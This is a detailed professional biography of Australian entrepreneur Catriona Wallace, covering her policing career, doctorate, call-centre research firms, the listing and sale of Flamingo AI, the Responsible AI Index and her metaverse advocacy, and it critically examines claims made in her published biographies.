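# Catriona Wallace: a professional biography

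## Education, doctoral research and call-centre consulting

Catriona Wallace is an Australian entrepreneur who studied how computers might do part of a manager's work, ran research and consulting firms that served call centres, and then founded Flamingo AI, which sold software assistants to financial firms. Since 2020 she has advised companies and governments on responsible AI, which means designing and using AI so that it is fair, safe, transparent and accountable. One of her organisations helped start the Responsible AI Index, a survey that scores Australian organisations on how well they do this.

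### From the police to organisational behaviour

Wallace first planned to go into farming. In Speakers Corner's *Do We Have Unconscious Bias in AI?* (2019), an interview on a British speakers' agency's website, she recalled spending a couple of years on an agriculture course, noticing that most of her fellow students were becoming investment bankers, and leaving to join the police. She entered the New South Wales Police Force at 19 and served for almost four years in Kings Cross and The Rocks, two inner districts of Sydney. An interview article on the website The Brilliant dates her departure to 1990, which is about the latest year consistent with her age at joining, her length of service and her birth in 1965 or 1966.

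In the same article she traced her academic interest to her police work. She thought the force was dysfunctional, believed she could see why, and wondered whether technology could improve it. She gave this account in 2021, when she was already known for AI, so it may make the link between policing and technology seem more direct than it was at the time. Her later studies do fit the account. She took an arts degree and a master's degree, and then a doctorate at the University of New South Wales.

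Her field was organisational behaviour, the study of how people act in organisations, including how others lead, motivate and manage them. Lee and Treacy (1987), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Control*, describe one of its oldest problems, which goes back to Frederick Taylor and Max Weber: how does an organisation get individuals with different goals to pull towards a single one? The usual answer is that somebody leads them. Wallace's doctorate took up a theory that questions how much of that work needs a person. (The label she uses for her specialism, according to The CEO Magazine's *Dr Catriona Wallace*, is "Organisational Behaviour: Human Technology Interaction".)

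### Substitutes for leadership

Most leadership research before the late 1970s studied which traits good leaders had or which kinds of behaviour got results. In 1978 Steven Kerr and John Jermier looked instead at the leader's surroundings. Their theory of substitutes for leadership holds that features of a task, a workforce or an organisation can replace part of what a leader does and make the leader less necessary.

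The reasoning is that a subordinate may need someone to explain the goal, set the method, judge the work or offer encouragement, but a leader adds little by providing something the subordinate already gets elsewhere. According to Lee and Treacy, House and Mitchell argued in 1974 that when both the goal and the path to it are clear, further clarification from a boss is redundant, and subordinates experience it as needlessly close control.

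Workers may get guidance and support from sources other than a manager. They may already know what to do from their training and experience. If a job has only one correct method, nobody needs to choose the method, and if workers can see at once whether the job has gone right, nobody needs to report the result. Close colleagues can also give advice and support.

The theory allows for three easily confused effects. A *substitute* does the leader's work. A *neutraliser* stops the leader's actions from having an effect, without replacing them. An *enhancer* strengthens the effect of the leader's actions.

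Call centres are a good example because their software does things managers do. If a bank had twelve agents on shift under one supervisor and no software, the supervisor would have to decide who takes the next caller, teach each new agent what to ask when someone reports a lost card, and monitor who is doing well.

An automatic call distributor, the system that queues incoming calls and sends each one to an agent, takes over the first of these jobs completely. It can find the agent who has been idle longest and route the next caller there. This is a clear case of substitution, because nobody asks the supervisor where to send a call or would gain by asking.

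The on-screen script is a less clear case. It is partly a substitute too, because it gives the new agent the lost-card questions in the right order, so the agent no longer depends on the supervisor for procedure. But if a caller is distressed and the supervisor thinks the agent should skip the fourth question, software that will not move on without an answer neutralises the supervisor's judgement without putting anything better in its place. How often this happens will depend on the work. Jansen and Callaghan (2014) note in *Call Centre Job Differences*, a study of South African call centres, that outbound telemarketing usually follows standard scripts, while the calls that customers make to a company vary more.

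Drawing on earlier research, Jansen and Callaghan also list the performance data a call centre can track: calls per agent, the average speed of answer, the share of time each agent spends handling calls, who is on a break, and how long the paperwork after a call takes. These figures are available live and in cumulative reports. Agents who can see their own figures get feedback without a supervisor, but if only the supervisor can see them, the supervisor becomes more powerful, which is enhancement.

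Lee and Treacy describe a case in which some sales representatives saw a computer system as an enhancer of management and others saw it as a substitute. A large pharmaceutical manufacturer issued laptops to its national sales force. Many representatives resisted because they thought the system would let management watch them more closely. Representatives in a couple of districts welcomed it and believed that the information on it made them less dependent on head office and less subject to its control.

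Much of the supervisor's job lies outside all three functions. *Voices from higher up the ladder* (2013), a study of nine Australian call centres, found that team leaders coach, mentor, train and communicate as well as supervise and evaluate, and that the role is integral to how well the centres work. Staff can get very little mentoring from a distributor, a script or a report. The theory is therefore best read one function at a time, because it is not detailed enough to show whether a computer can replace the supervisor altogether.

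Tests of the theory have had mixed results. In 1981, Howell and Dorfman matched particular substitutes with particular leader behaviours and reported that the substitutes they measured were not strong. A 1979 study by Jermier and Berkes is of some interest here because its subjects were police. Where police tasks varied a lot, a leader's directing and instructing explained less of officers' job satisfaction and commitment. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which routine work makes a leader redundant. Lee and Treacy took the finding as a reason to expect substitutes to matter more in unstable conditions.

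### The thesis

Wallace's doctoral thesis is titled *Computer technology as a substitute for leadership: an empirical investigation*. She later told The Brilliant that she had looked at when technology would "replace, enhance or detract from" the effect of a human leader, which closely matches Kerr and Jermier's substitute, enhancer and neutraliser. She told Speakers Corner that she had built statistical models of when machines provide better leadership than humans. Neither interview covers whom she studied, what measures she used or what she found. The title and her remarks suggest a quantitative study of whether, and under what conditions, computers do a leader's work.

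Wallace called her doctoral research the first study of its kind in The Brilliant, and in the Speakers Corner interview she described herself as one of the first people in the world to examine the subject in depth. The second claim is easier to defend, because Lee and Treacy had already studied whether information technology can act as a substitute for leadership seventeen years before the date on Wallace's thesis. They mailed questionnaires to 180 users of information systems at seven sites, mostly departments of large manufacturing firms. They received 136 back and kept 126 after removing the poorly completed ones. Each user rated, on a seven-point scale, how far the technology had changed control in his or her small work group.

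Lee and Treacy compared two explanations. In the first, computers help leaders to lead by clarifying tasks, assigning work and standardising procedure. In the second, computers replace leaders by giving workers knowledge, feedback and contact with colleagues. The two explained the answers equally well, and their measures were highly correlated, so Lee and Treacy concluded that either model would do. The result could also mean that their questionnaire could not distinguish between computers that support a boss and computers that replace one, a distinction central to the theory. If Wallace's models could separate the two, her thesis went further than their study on this point, though it would still not be the first study in the area.

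Wang, Sha and Ho (2013) later started from the same theory in *Virtual leader of a virtual team* and ran an experiment with 106 teams in which computer systems replaced human leaders. This addressed the question more directly than asking people how their software affects them.

Wallace's doctoral thesis is dated 2004, but The Brilliant gives 2007 as the year she completed her PhD. A university may confer a degree some time after the candidate submits, though three years would be a long wait. For the research, 2004 is the safer date because it appears on the thesis, but the year of the degree remains unsettled.

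### ACA Research and Fifth Quadrant

By then Wallace had been in business for years. The Brilliant places the founding of two firms, the market research company ACA Research and the consultancy Fifth Quadrant, after the doctorate, and other biographies give 2005. Both dates are too late. When the telecommunications company Telstra (2013) gave Fifth Quadrant a business award, it said that Wallace and James Organ had set the firm up in 1998 as a research and publishing business. Fifth Quadrant gave the same year in its own press releases. ACA Research dates from 1993, according to Daily Research News Online's *Australia's ACA Research Becomes Fifth Quadrant* (2023), and in 1998 it published *Call Centre Hang-Ups*, a report on people who work in call centres.

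These dates also fit better with the account Wallace gave Speakers Corner, in which she went straight from the police to the market research company and the customer experience firm, and did her PhD alongside that work.

Two firms have used the name Fifth Quadrant. Wallace led the first, the 1998 firm, as chief executive. The second is ACA Research, which took the name in August 2023, with Organ as managing director. Organ is the clear link between them, having also co-founded the first, and both had their offices in North Sydney. Wallace's link to ACA Research is less well documented. The Brilliant calls her a co-founder, but Daily Research News Online's report of the renaming does not mention her. The founding year of 1993 now given for Fifth Quadrant is ACA Research's.

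A third name, callcentres.net, belongs to the same group. In 2004 callcentres.net published ACA Research's benchmarking report on the Australian and New Zealand call-centre industry, and in 2009 Wallace was working under that name as an analyst. A research and publishing business of 1998 closely resembles callcentres.net, so Fifth Quadrant may have begun under that name and changed it later, though this is an inference from the overlap in people and products.

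Wallace's early work was mainly benchmarking, which involves surveying many call centres on the same measures so that managers can compare their centre with others. She also wrote a handbook for those managers, *The Complete Guide to Call & Contact Centre Management*, which is mentioned in her Dynamic Business author biography, *Catriona Wallace*.

The research gave her a public voice in the industry, which she used to defend the unpopular practice of offshoring, or moving customer support to countries such as India and the Philippines. IT Brief New Zealand's *Offshoring call centres and empowering women* (2009) describes her as a staunch supporter of it. By her own estimates, offshoring was less common than one might expect from her argument. She put outsourcing at 12 per cent of the Australian industry, with half of that offshore, or about 6 per cent of the total. For New Zealand she estimated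 13 per cent outsourced and a tenth of that offshore, or a little over 1 per cent of the total. She expected growth, since three in ten Australian organisations had outsourcing among their top ten priorities for 2009–10.

She argued that these jobs empower women in developing countries, with benefits that spread into their communities. Her evidence was that the audience at a conference debate in which she took part had unanimously agreed, which is weak evidence about call-centre agents' pay or hours. The other side's evidence was little better. A contributor to the blog of TUANZ, a New Zealand industry group, cited a web poll in which more than 70 per cent of respondents claimed to avoid outsourced call centres, but conceded that the poll was small.

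By 2013 Fifth Quadrant had moved from call centres to customer experience, which means designing and measuring how customers deal with a company across phone, web and other channels. It sold strategies to the executive teams of large companies and government agencies, with the aim of engaging customers more, raising revenue and lowering operating costs. Telstra listed the contact centre as one channel alongside social media, video and face-to-face dealings. Fifth Quadrant also continued its call-centre work. In April, according to a release from Fifth Quadrant (2013), Wallace signed an agreement that made the firm official research partner of the ATA, the industry body for Australian contact centres, whose members would get its surveys, data and reports.

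In July 2013 the firm won Telstra's Medium Business Award for New South Wales and then the overall title, NSW Business of the Year. Dynamic Business' *NSW Business of the Year announced* (2013) reported growth of 30 per cent a year for five years. That would make the firm almost four times its earlier size, though the article does not specify whether the growth was in revenue, profit or staff. Wallace credited the firm's specialist knowledge, its innovations and a culture that backed strong women leaders. Lifehacker Australia profiled her after the win, giving her job as "CEO and Customer Experience Futurist" and noting that her firm was competing with multinational consultancies.

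In October, Fifth Quadrant (2013) announced a joint consulting programme with Ambiata, a data company preparing to spin out of NICTA, Australia's national research organisation for information technology. Ambiata had used NICTA's machine-learning research to build a service that tailored what each customer sees. The two firms called their goal a "Segment of One", meaning that a company would treat each customer individually instead of sorting customers into groups. Wallace said in the announcement that customers spend at least 14 per cent more with organisations that do this, but the announcement included no source for the figure.

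Their named client was NRMA Motoring & Services. The two firms examined NRMA's data across its motoring business and related parts of the group, mapped its current state, and set out the best future arrangement. Romesh Lokuge, NRMA's general manager of business intelligence, said that the organisation was "just laying the foundation".

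## Flamingo AI, from start-up to sale

Fifth Quadrant advised companies on how to treat each customer individually. Wallace's next company, Flamingo, sold software for doing this, mainly to banks and insurers. Their products are hard to sell online because customers have to choose between options they may not understand, and many give up before paying. Wallace told Business News Australia in 2016 that online conversion, the share of prospective customers who go on to buy, was around 1 to 3 per cent. Some of the others were presumably comparing prices, but even a small improvement on such a low rate would be worth a lot to an insurer.

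### How the product worked

Flamingo turned a purchase into a guided conversation. *Agreement to Acquire Software Company Flamingo Customer Experience Inc* (2016), in which the small listed company Cre8tek announced its agreement to buy the business, gives the fullest early description. A seller using Flamingo sent the customer a link to what Flamingo called a journey. The customer worked through the options, put together a product within limits set by the seller, and could chat with one of the seller's employees, who helped the customer get a quotation and then pay.

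Meanwhile the software recorded every question, answer, keystroke and chat message, and data-mining algorithms searched them for patterns. The aim was to automate more of the conversation with each completed journey, until employees had little or nothing left to do. For example, if people buying home contents insurance often asked what an excess was, an employee would at first type out the explanation each time. Once the software had recorded enough of these exchanges, it could give the explanation itself, and the employee could handle more unusual questions. In the terms of Wallace's doctorate, the software began as an enhancer of the employee and was meant to become a substitute.

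The software learned from completed sales, but clients bought it because they had too few sales, so they had to keep employees in the conversation until enough had gone through. Cre8tek reported a material increase in existing clients' conversion rates but gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how well the method worked.

### First clients and investors

Accounts differ on whether Wallace founded Flamingo in 2013 or 2014. According to Cre8tek, Flamingo entered the market in mid-2014 with a pilot at National Australia Bank, where it helped sign up small and medium-sized business customers. Flamingo's board thought the pilot had gone very well and decided that the United States was the best place to grow. The company put its commercial team in New York and kept its developers in Sydney. By June 2016 its clients included several business lines of Nationwide, a large American insurer, as well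 as Prime Financial, Quay Credit Union and the NY Daily Gazette.

In April 2015 the research firm Gartner named Flamingo one of five innovative "Cool Vendors" in customer relationship management and customer support. Flamingo had been selling its product for less than a year, so the label is better evidence that its idea was new than that its business worked.

Cathie Reid, a co-founder of the Epic pharmacy group, was an early backer of Flamingo. She invested after Wallace pitched the idea to her at a Commonwealth Bank conference for women. According to Reid's website, she joined the board, and a further round of private investment in mid-2015 paid for the American expansion. Late that year Flamingo began looking for venture capital in the United States. Cre8tek approached the company during that search, and the board changed its plans.

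### The backdoor listing

In a backdoor listing, also called a reverse takeover, a private company joins a stock exchange by being acquired by a listed company. The listed company usually pays in new shares, issuing so many that the private company's owners end up with a large, often controlling, stake in the combined business. The private company's business and managers take over, although the listed company is formally the buyer.

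Cre8tek had about 234 million shares and agreed to issue about 273 million more to Flamingo's owners, which would give them 53 per cent of the enlarged company. Wallace alone expected to have about 22.5 per cent of the votes. Her share would fall to a little under 20 per cent after the company sold another 75 million shares to raise money, if she bought none of them.

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) treated the deal as a new listing, so Cre8tek had to satisfy the admission rules again, issue a prospectus and get its shareholders' approval. Its shares stopped trading in the meantime. Cre8tek hoped to resume trading in August 2016, and Business News Australia later gave a date of around 14 October, but the suspension lasted from 5 May to 17 November, according to ASX's *Cre8tek Limited* (2016). Wallace told SmartCompany that the process had been more rigorous than she could have imagined.

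The new shares sold at four cents each and raised A$3 million. Wallace planned to spend two-thirds of it on the company's AI and a third on sales and marketing. SmartCompany put Flamingo's value at A$24 million, which is consistent with the ASX notice's total of roughly 595 million shares at four cents each.

Wallace had several reasons for choosing the exchange over venture capital. She told SmartCompany that start-up founders spend half their time raising money, and she expected a listing to relieve her of some of that work. She also wanted to sell in Asia, and she believed that Australian investors were moving their money from mining into technology. (The listed company would later move in the other direction.)

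### The "second woman-led company" claim

Many biographies of Wallace describe Flamingo as the second woman-led company to list on the ASX. The claim goes back at least to the weeks before the listing, when Business News Australia reported that Cre8tek would be the second company in the ASX's top 500 with both a female chair (Reid) and a female chief executive (Wallace).

That version is about who runs large listed companies, not how many companies had women in charge when they listed. It is also doubtful, because a company worth A$24 million is unlikely to have been among the 500 largest on the ASX. The article named neither the other company nor a source for the count.

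Later versions changed what the claim was about. A biography from the Australian Institute of Company Directors called Flamingo the second female-led business to list, with "CEO and Chair" in brackets. Reid had resigned by the time it appeared. World Science Festival Brisbane's *Catriona Wallace* omitted the bracketed words and called Flamingo the "second only woman-led business ever to list".

This broadest version is very unlikely to be true. Reingold (2014) reported in Fortune that 1-Page, a San Francisco recruiting company founded and headed by Joanna Weidenmiller, had gone public on the ASX in November 2014. Flamingo could be second only if 1-Page was the only earlier company to list with a woman in charge. The version that requires both a female chair and a female chief executive could be right, but it needs a list of earlier companies to support it. SmartCompany's wording in 2016 is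 easier to defend: Flamingo was "one of the first" financial technology start-ups founded, led and chaired by women to list on the exchange.

### Revenue against the targets

Besides ordinary shares, Cre8tek gave Flamingo's owners three classes of performance shares, which would turn into ordinary shares if Flamingo met certain conditions. Class A depended on a contract and a security audit with a substantial American corporation. For Class B, Flamingo had to earn A$13 million of revenue in any 12-month period within three years of the deal's completion on 3 November 2016, and for Class C it had to earn A$28 million.

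The owners probably met the first condition. By 2019 no Class A shares remained, and Wallace's holding of ordinary shares had grown by about the number she was due to receive from the Class A shares.

The company fell far short of its revenue targets, although investors were optimistic for a while. In the second half of 2017 it changed its name from Cre8tek to Flamingo AI and raised more than A$15 million in two share sales. Its shares then traded at 8.5 cents, which valued the company at about A$96 million, according to Business News Australia. Revenue for that half-year was A$242,385, so investors were paying almost 200 times annualised revenue, which made sense only if sales were about to grow very quickly.

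They did not, as the accounts in Flamingo Ai's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) make clear. (The percentages are calculated from them.)

| | Year to June 2018 | Year to June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A$526,758 | A$769,683 |
| Revenue as a share of the A$13 million target | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| Revenue as a share of the A$28 million target | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Employee expenses | A$6,236,716 | A$5,306,437 |
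| Loss | A$8,212,374 | A$7,041,777 |
| Cash at year end | A$11,403,297 | A$5,018,109 |
| Full-time staff at year end | 42 | 21 |

Revenue grew by 46 per cent in the second of these years, but from a small base, and employees still cost about seven times what the company earned from sales. Flamingo also depended heavily on the government's research tax incentive. It received A$2.24 million in research tax offsets during the 2019 financial year, about four times the A$565,801 it collected from customers.

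### From customers to employees

Flamingo won and kept some clients. InvestSMART's *Fargo Enterprises Limited*, a dated list of the company's announcements, includes a contract extension with the health insurer CUA Health in October 2018 and, that December, a contract with Nationwide for an analytics application called LIBBY. But the share price fell from 3.8 cents in late July 2018 to 1.4 cents by the end of January 2019.

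In the 2019 financial year the company reviewed its business and decided it was selling to the wrong users. Virtual assistants for customers took a long time to sell and faced heavy competition. Flamingo expected assistants for employees to be quicker to sell and install. An employee could ask the software for a rule or procedure instead of searching for it. The reasons Flamingo gave were commercial, but a wrong answer may also do less harm when a trained employee reads it before the customer does.

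HSBC's Australian bank tried the employee assistant and then signed a contract for it in May 2019. Nationwide contracted for two. Flamingo was deliberately starting small with these large, well-known organisations and hoping to add users later, which would take time. The company had cut its quarterly operating spending from A$3.5 million to A$1.4 million over the year, partly by halving its staff, but even at the lower rate its A$5 million of cash would last less than a year without new income.

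Wallace stepped down as chief executive during this change. She had announced that she would do so when the company found a suitable successor, and on 11 July 2019 Olivier Cauderlier, who had joined as chief operating officer, took over. Wallace stayed as an executive director and led business development. Cauderlier told shareholders that the year had been disappointing for them and "confronting" for the team. He planned to turn the technology into a simpler product, a hub where employees could find and share knowledge.

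Business News Australia later reported that Wallace had announced her departure as both chief executive and director in February 2019, but she stayed on the board. She attended all 12 directors' meetings in the year to June 2019 and signed the directors' report that August. *Annual Report 30 June 2022* (2022), published by the same listed company under its later name, Odessa Minerals, lists her term as a director as 3 November 2016 to 17 January 2022. The mistake may come from an announcement on 22 February 2019 about changes to the chief executive, directors and senior staff.

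### Two attempts to sell the business

By May 2020 Flamingo had A$1.8 million left, enough for about two more quarters. It had tried to raise more money and concluded it was unlikely to succeed. Its shares had fallen to a tenth of a cent, which valued the company at A$1.1 million, less than the cash it had held a few months earlier.

That month Flamingo agreed to sell all its assets to Rymamay Investments, the trustee of a private investment trust, for A$100. The price was nominal because Rymamay would also take on certain employees and about A$200,000 of their accrued entitlements. The terms included a right to 20 per cent of any government rebates for research done up to the end of May. The Market Online reported that Wallace had received notice that her employment would end, but that she would stay on the board. Flamingo proposed that Cauderlier go on working for the buyer.

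The agreement lasted only a few weeks. After Rymamay examined the business, the two sides failed to agree on the terms of a formal contract, Sood (2020) reported on 16 June in *Flamingo AI acquisition scrapped*. The board gave itself 30 days to find another buyer. Business News Australia reported that the board would close the business on 31 July if it found none.

The next buyer was BDNM Investments, a company formed after the first sale collapsed. It was incorporated in Australia on 26 June, according to Insurance News' *Flamingo agrees sale to BDNM*. One of its directors, Natraj Balasubramaniam, worked from New York. BDNM agreed to pay A$500,000 for two subsidiaries, Flamingo Customer Experience and Flamingo Ventures, and planned to keep serving the existing clients and developing the knowledge hub.

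BDNM offered A$500,000, compared with Rymamay's A$100, but Rymamay would also have taken on the entitlements of Flamingo's staff. The staff had left by the time of BDNM's offer, so BDNM was not taking on those entitlements. If they count as part of Rymamay's price, the difference between the offers is closer to A$300,000. BDNM could also hold back A$100,000 for 12 months as security against warranty claims, The Market Online reported, and the price could fall further if customers had paid Flamingo in advance.

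The sale needed approval from Flamingo's shareholders, who were due to vote in October, and from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which examines foreign purchases of Australian businesses. The sale very probably went through. *Dr Catriona Wallace*, a biography on the website of the Australian technology research firm ADAPT, records the company's exit to "BDMN Investments" in 2020, transposing two letters of the buyer's name. The listed company later gave up the Flamingo name and looked for a different business, which is also consistent with a completed sale.

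### The diamond explorer

The remaining company was a shell, with a stock exchange listing, some cash and no business to run. It became Fargo Enterprises in November 2020, according to the investor website MarketBeat. Business News' *Fargo Enterprises* records that in 2021 the company announced a reverse takeover with Odessa Minerals, which was exploring for diamonds in Western Australia. Odessa used the same company to get onto the exchange that Flamingo had used when it was called Cre8tek, and its registration number had not changed.

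Wallace resigned as a director on 17 January 2022, and the shares resumed trading the next day under Odessa's name. The new business raised A$6 million, mainly to look for diamonds in the Kimberley region. By the following year, the company had moved much of its effort to battery and critical metals, according to Odessa Minerals' *Annual Report 30 June 2023* (2023).

The company merged every five old shares into one before relisting, and it sold new shares at two cents each. A share bought for four cents in the 2016 offer was therefore worth 0.4 of a cent at the new price, a loss of 90 per cent. Wallace's own shares lost value too. When she resigned, she still had 34.8 million of the merged shares, worth about A$700,000 at the two-cent price.

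Her biographies leave out nearly all of this. SXSW Sydney's *Catriona Wallace* says only that the company "exited in 2020". In start-up language, an exit is a sale or listing that lets founders and investors turn their shares into money, and most readers will take it to mean a success. The listed company was the seller in the BDNM deal, so it received the money, and its shareholders were left holding shares in the shell. The price was also tiny compared with the A$31 million in losses that Flamingo had accumulated by June 2019.

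The publicity for Day One's podcast interview *From Police Officer to AI Pioneer to Psychedelics* (2026) mentions "a $20M capital raise" as a milestone. The share sales of 2016 and 2017 raised about A$18.5 million, so the $20M is probably a rounded total for several raisings. The largest brought in about half that amount.

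## Ethical AI Advisory and the Responsible Metaverse Alliance

On 23 April 2020, before Flamingo AI had found a buyer, Wallace launched Ethical AI Advisory, a Sydney consultancy, as founder and chief executive. After selling AI to large companies at Flamingo, she now offered to advise such companies on the harm it might do.

### Advice for boards

In its launch announcement, Ethical AI Advisory (2020) offered boards, chief executives and leadership teams ethical frameworks and toolkits, help building human rights into their strategy and operations, and coaching, but did not list software testing.

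Wallace's case was mostly about risk. Spending on AI was growing quickly, the pandemic would probably speed it up, and few laws covered how companies should use the technology. A company whose algorithm made biased or mistaken decisions might therefore discover the problem only after it had done harm. The firm cited a Gartner forecast that 85 per cent of AI projects would have erroneous outcomes within two years. That forecast is hard to test because almost any system makes some errors.

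Her example was the Apple Card, whose algorithm, she said, gave men vastly higher credit limits than women with the same income. New York's financial regulator investigated the complaints and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The example still illustrates the risk to a company's reputation, because the criticism came long before anyone outside the bank had established how the algorithm made its decisions.

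### The 2019 government work

According to the announcement, Wallace had worked closely with Ed Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, and Karen Andrews, then the minister for industry, science and technology, on the ethics guidelines that the government released in November 2019. These set out eight voluntary principles for AI, including fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability.

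A second statement came from her business partner, Gradient Institute, whose *Turbocharging ethical AI in Australia* (2020) lists Ethical AI Advisory among the contributors to the guidelines and to a discussion paper that the Human Rights Commission launched in December 2019. The firm launched four months after the discussion paper, so the statement presumably refers to Wallace herself.

"Contributed" could mean anything from drafting text to commenting on a draft. Wallace probably took part in some way, but the stronger claim that she worked closely with the minister and the commissioner to develop the guidelines relies on her own firm's account.

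### Joining the Gradient Institute

The Gradient Institute is a non-profit research organisation that the insurer IAG founded in 2019 and sponsors. Gradient and Ethical AI Advisory signed an alliance in September 2020 because they had different skills. For example, if a bank worried that its lending model was unfair to women, Gradient could measure the model's decisions, and Wallace's firm could advise on which executive should be accountable for them and what the board should ask.

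A year later the two organisations combined. Gradient Institute's *Welcome to the Ethical AI Advisory team* (6 October 2021) announced that Wallace had joined Gradient's board and its executive team as Chief Relationship Officer.

Her departure date from Gradient is harder to establish. Foyster (2022), in *Dr Catriona Wallace On The Importance Of Embracing AI and Digital Change*, called her Gradient's executive director in July 2022, and still the chief executive of Ethical AI Advisory. That October, she and three Gradient colleagues completed *The metaverse and the NSW Government* (Lu, McCalman and colleagues, 2022), a report for the New South Wales Government. In February 2023, though, she told an interviewer that she had "partnered with a company called the Gradient Institute" on that work. Her biography in a white paper published that May, *The Metaverse and Standards* (Wallace and Rosenberg,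 2023), lists several other posts but none at Gradient.

She therefore probably left between October 2022 and May 2023. An undated biography on her next organisation's website still lists her as a Gradient director. She may have kept the board seat after giving up the executive job, or the page may be out of date.

### The Responsible AI Index

The partnership's longest-lasting product is the Responsible AI Index, which Wallace conceived and developed with Fifth Quadrant, whose name goes back to the firm she co-founded in 1998. The index's method resembles the benchmarking she once did for call centres.

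Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient released the first edition in 2021, with sponsorship from IAG and Telstra. It covered 416 organisations and came with a self-assessment tool that any company could use. Only 8 per cent of the organisations reached the top band, "maturing", according to Computer Weekly's *Australian organisations lack maturity in responsible AI*. Wallace pointed out that only three in ten claimed to be highly capable of deploying AI responsibly.

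The 2022 edition surveyed 439 executives responsible for AI. The share of organisations in the top band fell to 3 per cent and the share in the bottom band fell from 20 to 14 per cent, so more were in the middle, but the average did not change. Wallace called the results "disappointingly flat" when Fifth Quadrant (2023) published them in May 2023.

The best-known finding of that edition is the "action gap" between the 82 per cent of businesses that believed they were following best practice and the 24 per cent that were taking deliberate steps to do so. That description comes from the press release and is a little misleading. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Maturity Index 2022* explains that both figures are averages. Executives read a statement about each of the government's eight principles, such as "Our AI systems are designed to be human-centered at their core", and on average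 82 per cent agreed. The survey paired each statement with one action, and on average 24 per cent had taken it.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the pairings, and some of them are loose. For example, the Index paired human-centred design with the action of reviewing databases for potential bias. Transurban, a toll-road operator that sponsored the 2022 edition, uses AI to spot debris and stopped vehicles. Such a company could truthfully call this kind of system human-centred without having any database of people to check for bias, and the Index would count this towards the gap. Loose pairings probably don't explain the whole 58-point gap, but it is not a count of companies that fail to do what they claim.

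The same edition gave organisations an average score of 66 if their chief executive led the AI strategy and 61 if not. Wallace took this as evidence that responsible AI "starts at the top". She may be right, but the gap could also arise because companies that already take AI seriously are more likely to have their chief executive lead the strategy.

The scoring in the latest edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), is easier to follow. Respondents answer questions about 45 practices, and their organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented, one for each it plans to implement, and none for the rest. The practices fall into five groups (accountability, safety, fairness, transparency and explainability), and each group contributes up to 20 points towards a total of 100, however many practices it contains. Explainability has six practices and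 accountability has thirteen, so one explainability practice adds up to 3.3 points to the total and one accountability practice up to 1.5.

Because plans earn points, an organisation that has done nothing, but says it plans to do everything, scores 50. That puts it in the second-highest band, "implementing", which is meant for organisations with solid frameworks already in place. Few respondents can be so extreme, since organisations in that band report 18 or 19 implemented practices on average, but counting plans raises everybody's score.

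| Edition | Respondents | Mean score | Top band | Share in top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 416 | 62 | Maturing (80 or more) | 8% |
| 2022 | 439 | 62 | Maturing (80 or more) | 3% |
| 2024 | 413 | 44 | Leading (70 or more) | 8% |
| 2025 | 418 | 43 | Leading (70 or more) | 12% |

The apparent drop from 62 to 44 coincided with Fifth Quadrant's changes to the Index and its scale in 2024. For example, the label "developing" meant a score of 65 to 79 in 2022 but now means 25 to 49. The first two editions are comparable with each other. The last two are broadly comparable, although Fifth Quadrant added some practices in 2025 to match a new voluntary safety standard. The one-point fall between the last two editions is too small to mean much.

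In 2025, 49 per cent of the organisations kept full documentation of how they developed their AI, but only 21 per cent had checked a vendor's performance claims when planning to use a system whose workings they could not see. A quarter had given someone a clearly designated role for responsible AI. Respondents nevertheless rated their own ability to build a responsible AI system at 7.4 out of 10.

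All of this is self-reported in a 15-minute online survey by people who help set their organisation's AI strategy, and nobody checks whether the documentation exists. The 2025 sample also leaves out organisations with fewer than 20 employees and those not yet adopting AI, so it does not represent Australian business as a whole. The people behind the Index also stood to gain from its message. The first edition found that companies needed help with responsible AI, which Wallace and Gradient were selling at the time. IAG, which sponsored the first two editions, had founded Gradient.

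Still, the Index has outlasted the consultancy that launched it. The federal government's National AI Centre sponsored the 2025 edition, which credits Wallace with originating the concept and names her and Fifth Quadrant as joint owners of the intellectual property.

### *Checkmate Humanity*

Wallace published *Checkmate Humanity: The How and Why of Responsible AI* in August 2022 with Sam Kirshner and Richard Vidgen, both academics at the University of New South Wales. She traced her interest in the subject to her years selling AI to multinational companies, when she noticed that her customers knew little about ethics or how to use technology responsibly.

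The "why" in the subtitle is the harm AI can do at scale when nobody is looking for it, and the "how" is management. In Wallace's account, leaders adopt responsible AI as a strategy and staff carry it out, so it cannot be left to engineers. In a 2022 report for the software company ServiceNow, summarised by Foyster, she also predicted that ethics would move from academic discussion into business strategy because customers and employees would prefer companies that could demonstrate it. The Index gives this prediction only limited support. In 2022, 61 per cent of organisations thought the benefits of responsible AI outweighed the costs, up from 49 per cent, but their average score had not improved.

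She and her co-authors were already planning a second *Checkmate Humanity*, about the metaverse.

### From AI to virtual worlds

The metaverse is a loose name for shared, immersive virtual worlds entered through headsets or screens. In VISION by Protiviti's podcast interview *Checkmate humanity* (2023), Wallace said that when Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta and put US$10 billion into building the metaverse, she knew she had to switch to it from AI. Zuckerberg announced the new name in late October 2021, about three weeks after she joined Gradient's board.

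She launched the Responsible Metaverse Alliance in July 2022. Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, its eSafety Commissioner and Victor Dominello, the New South Wales minister for digital government, took part in the launch. She told Foyster that she would give the Alliance "150 per cent" of her time. Four months after the launch, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public attention turned to AI, the field she was leaving.

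The Responsible Metaverse Alliance's *About Us* describes the organisation as a social enterprise and an international movement. Its chief scientist was Louis Rosenberg, an American engineer who built an early augmented reality system for the US Air Force in 1992. Sarah Klain, who had worked at Gradient, became chief executive.

### The harms and the remedies

The Alliance's main argument was that social media had already done serious harm and virtual worlds give companies more ways to influence people, so companies should have to show that their platforms are safe before using them on the public. Its *Charter* lists risks including harassment, anonymity, data collection, disputes over virtual property and the energy cost of blockchains.

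It gives two cases. Nina Jane Patel, a British woman testing a Meta virtual venue, said that three or four male avatars surrounded and sexually assaulted her avatar within a minute of her arrival. Meta responded with a tool that keeps other avatars at a distance. In the second, a journalist found that a stranger had bought the virtual version of his home in a game called Upland and was renting it out for about four cents a month. The first case is a much better argument for regulation than the second.

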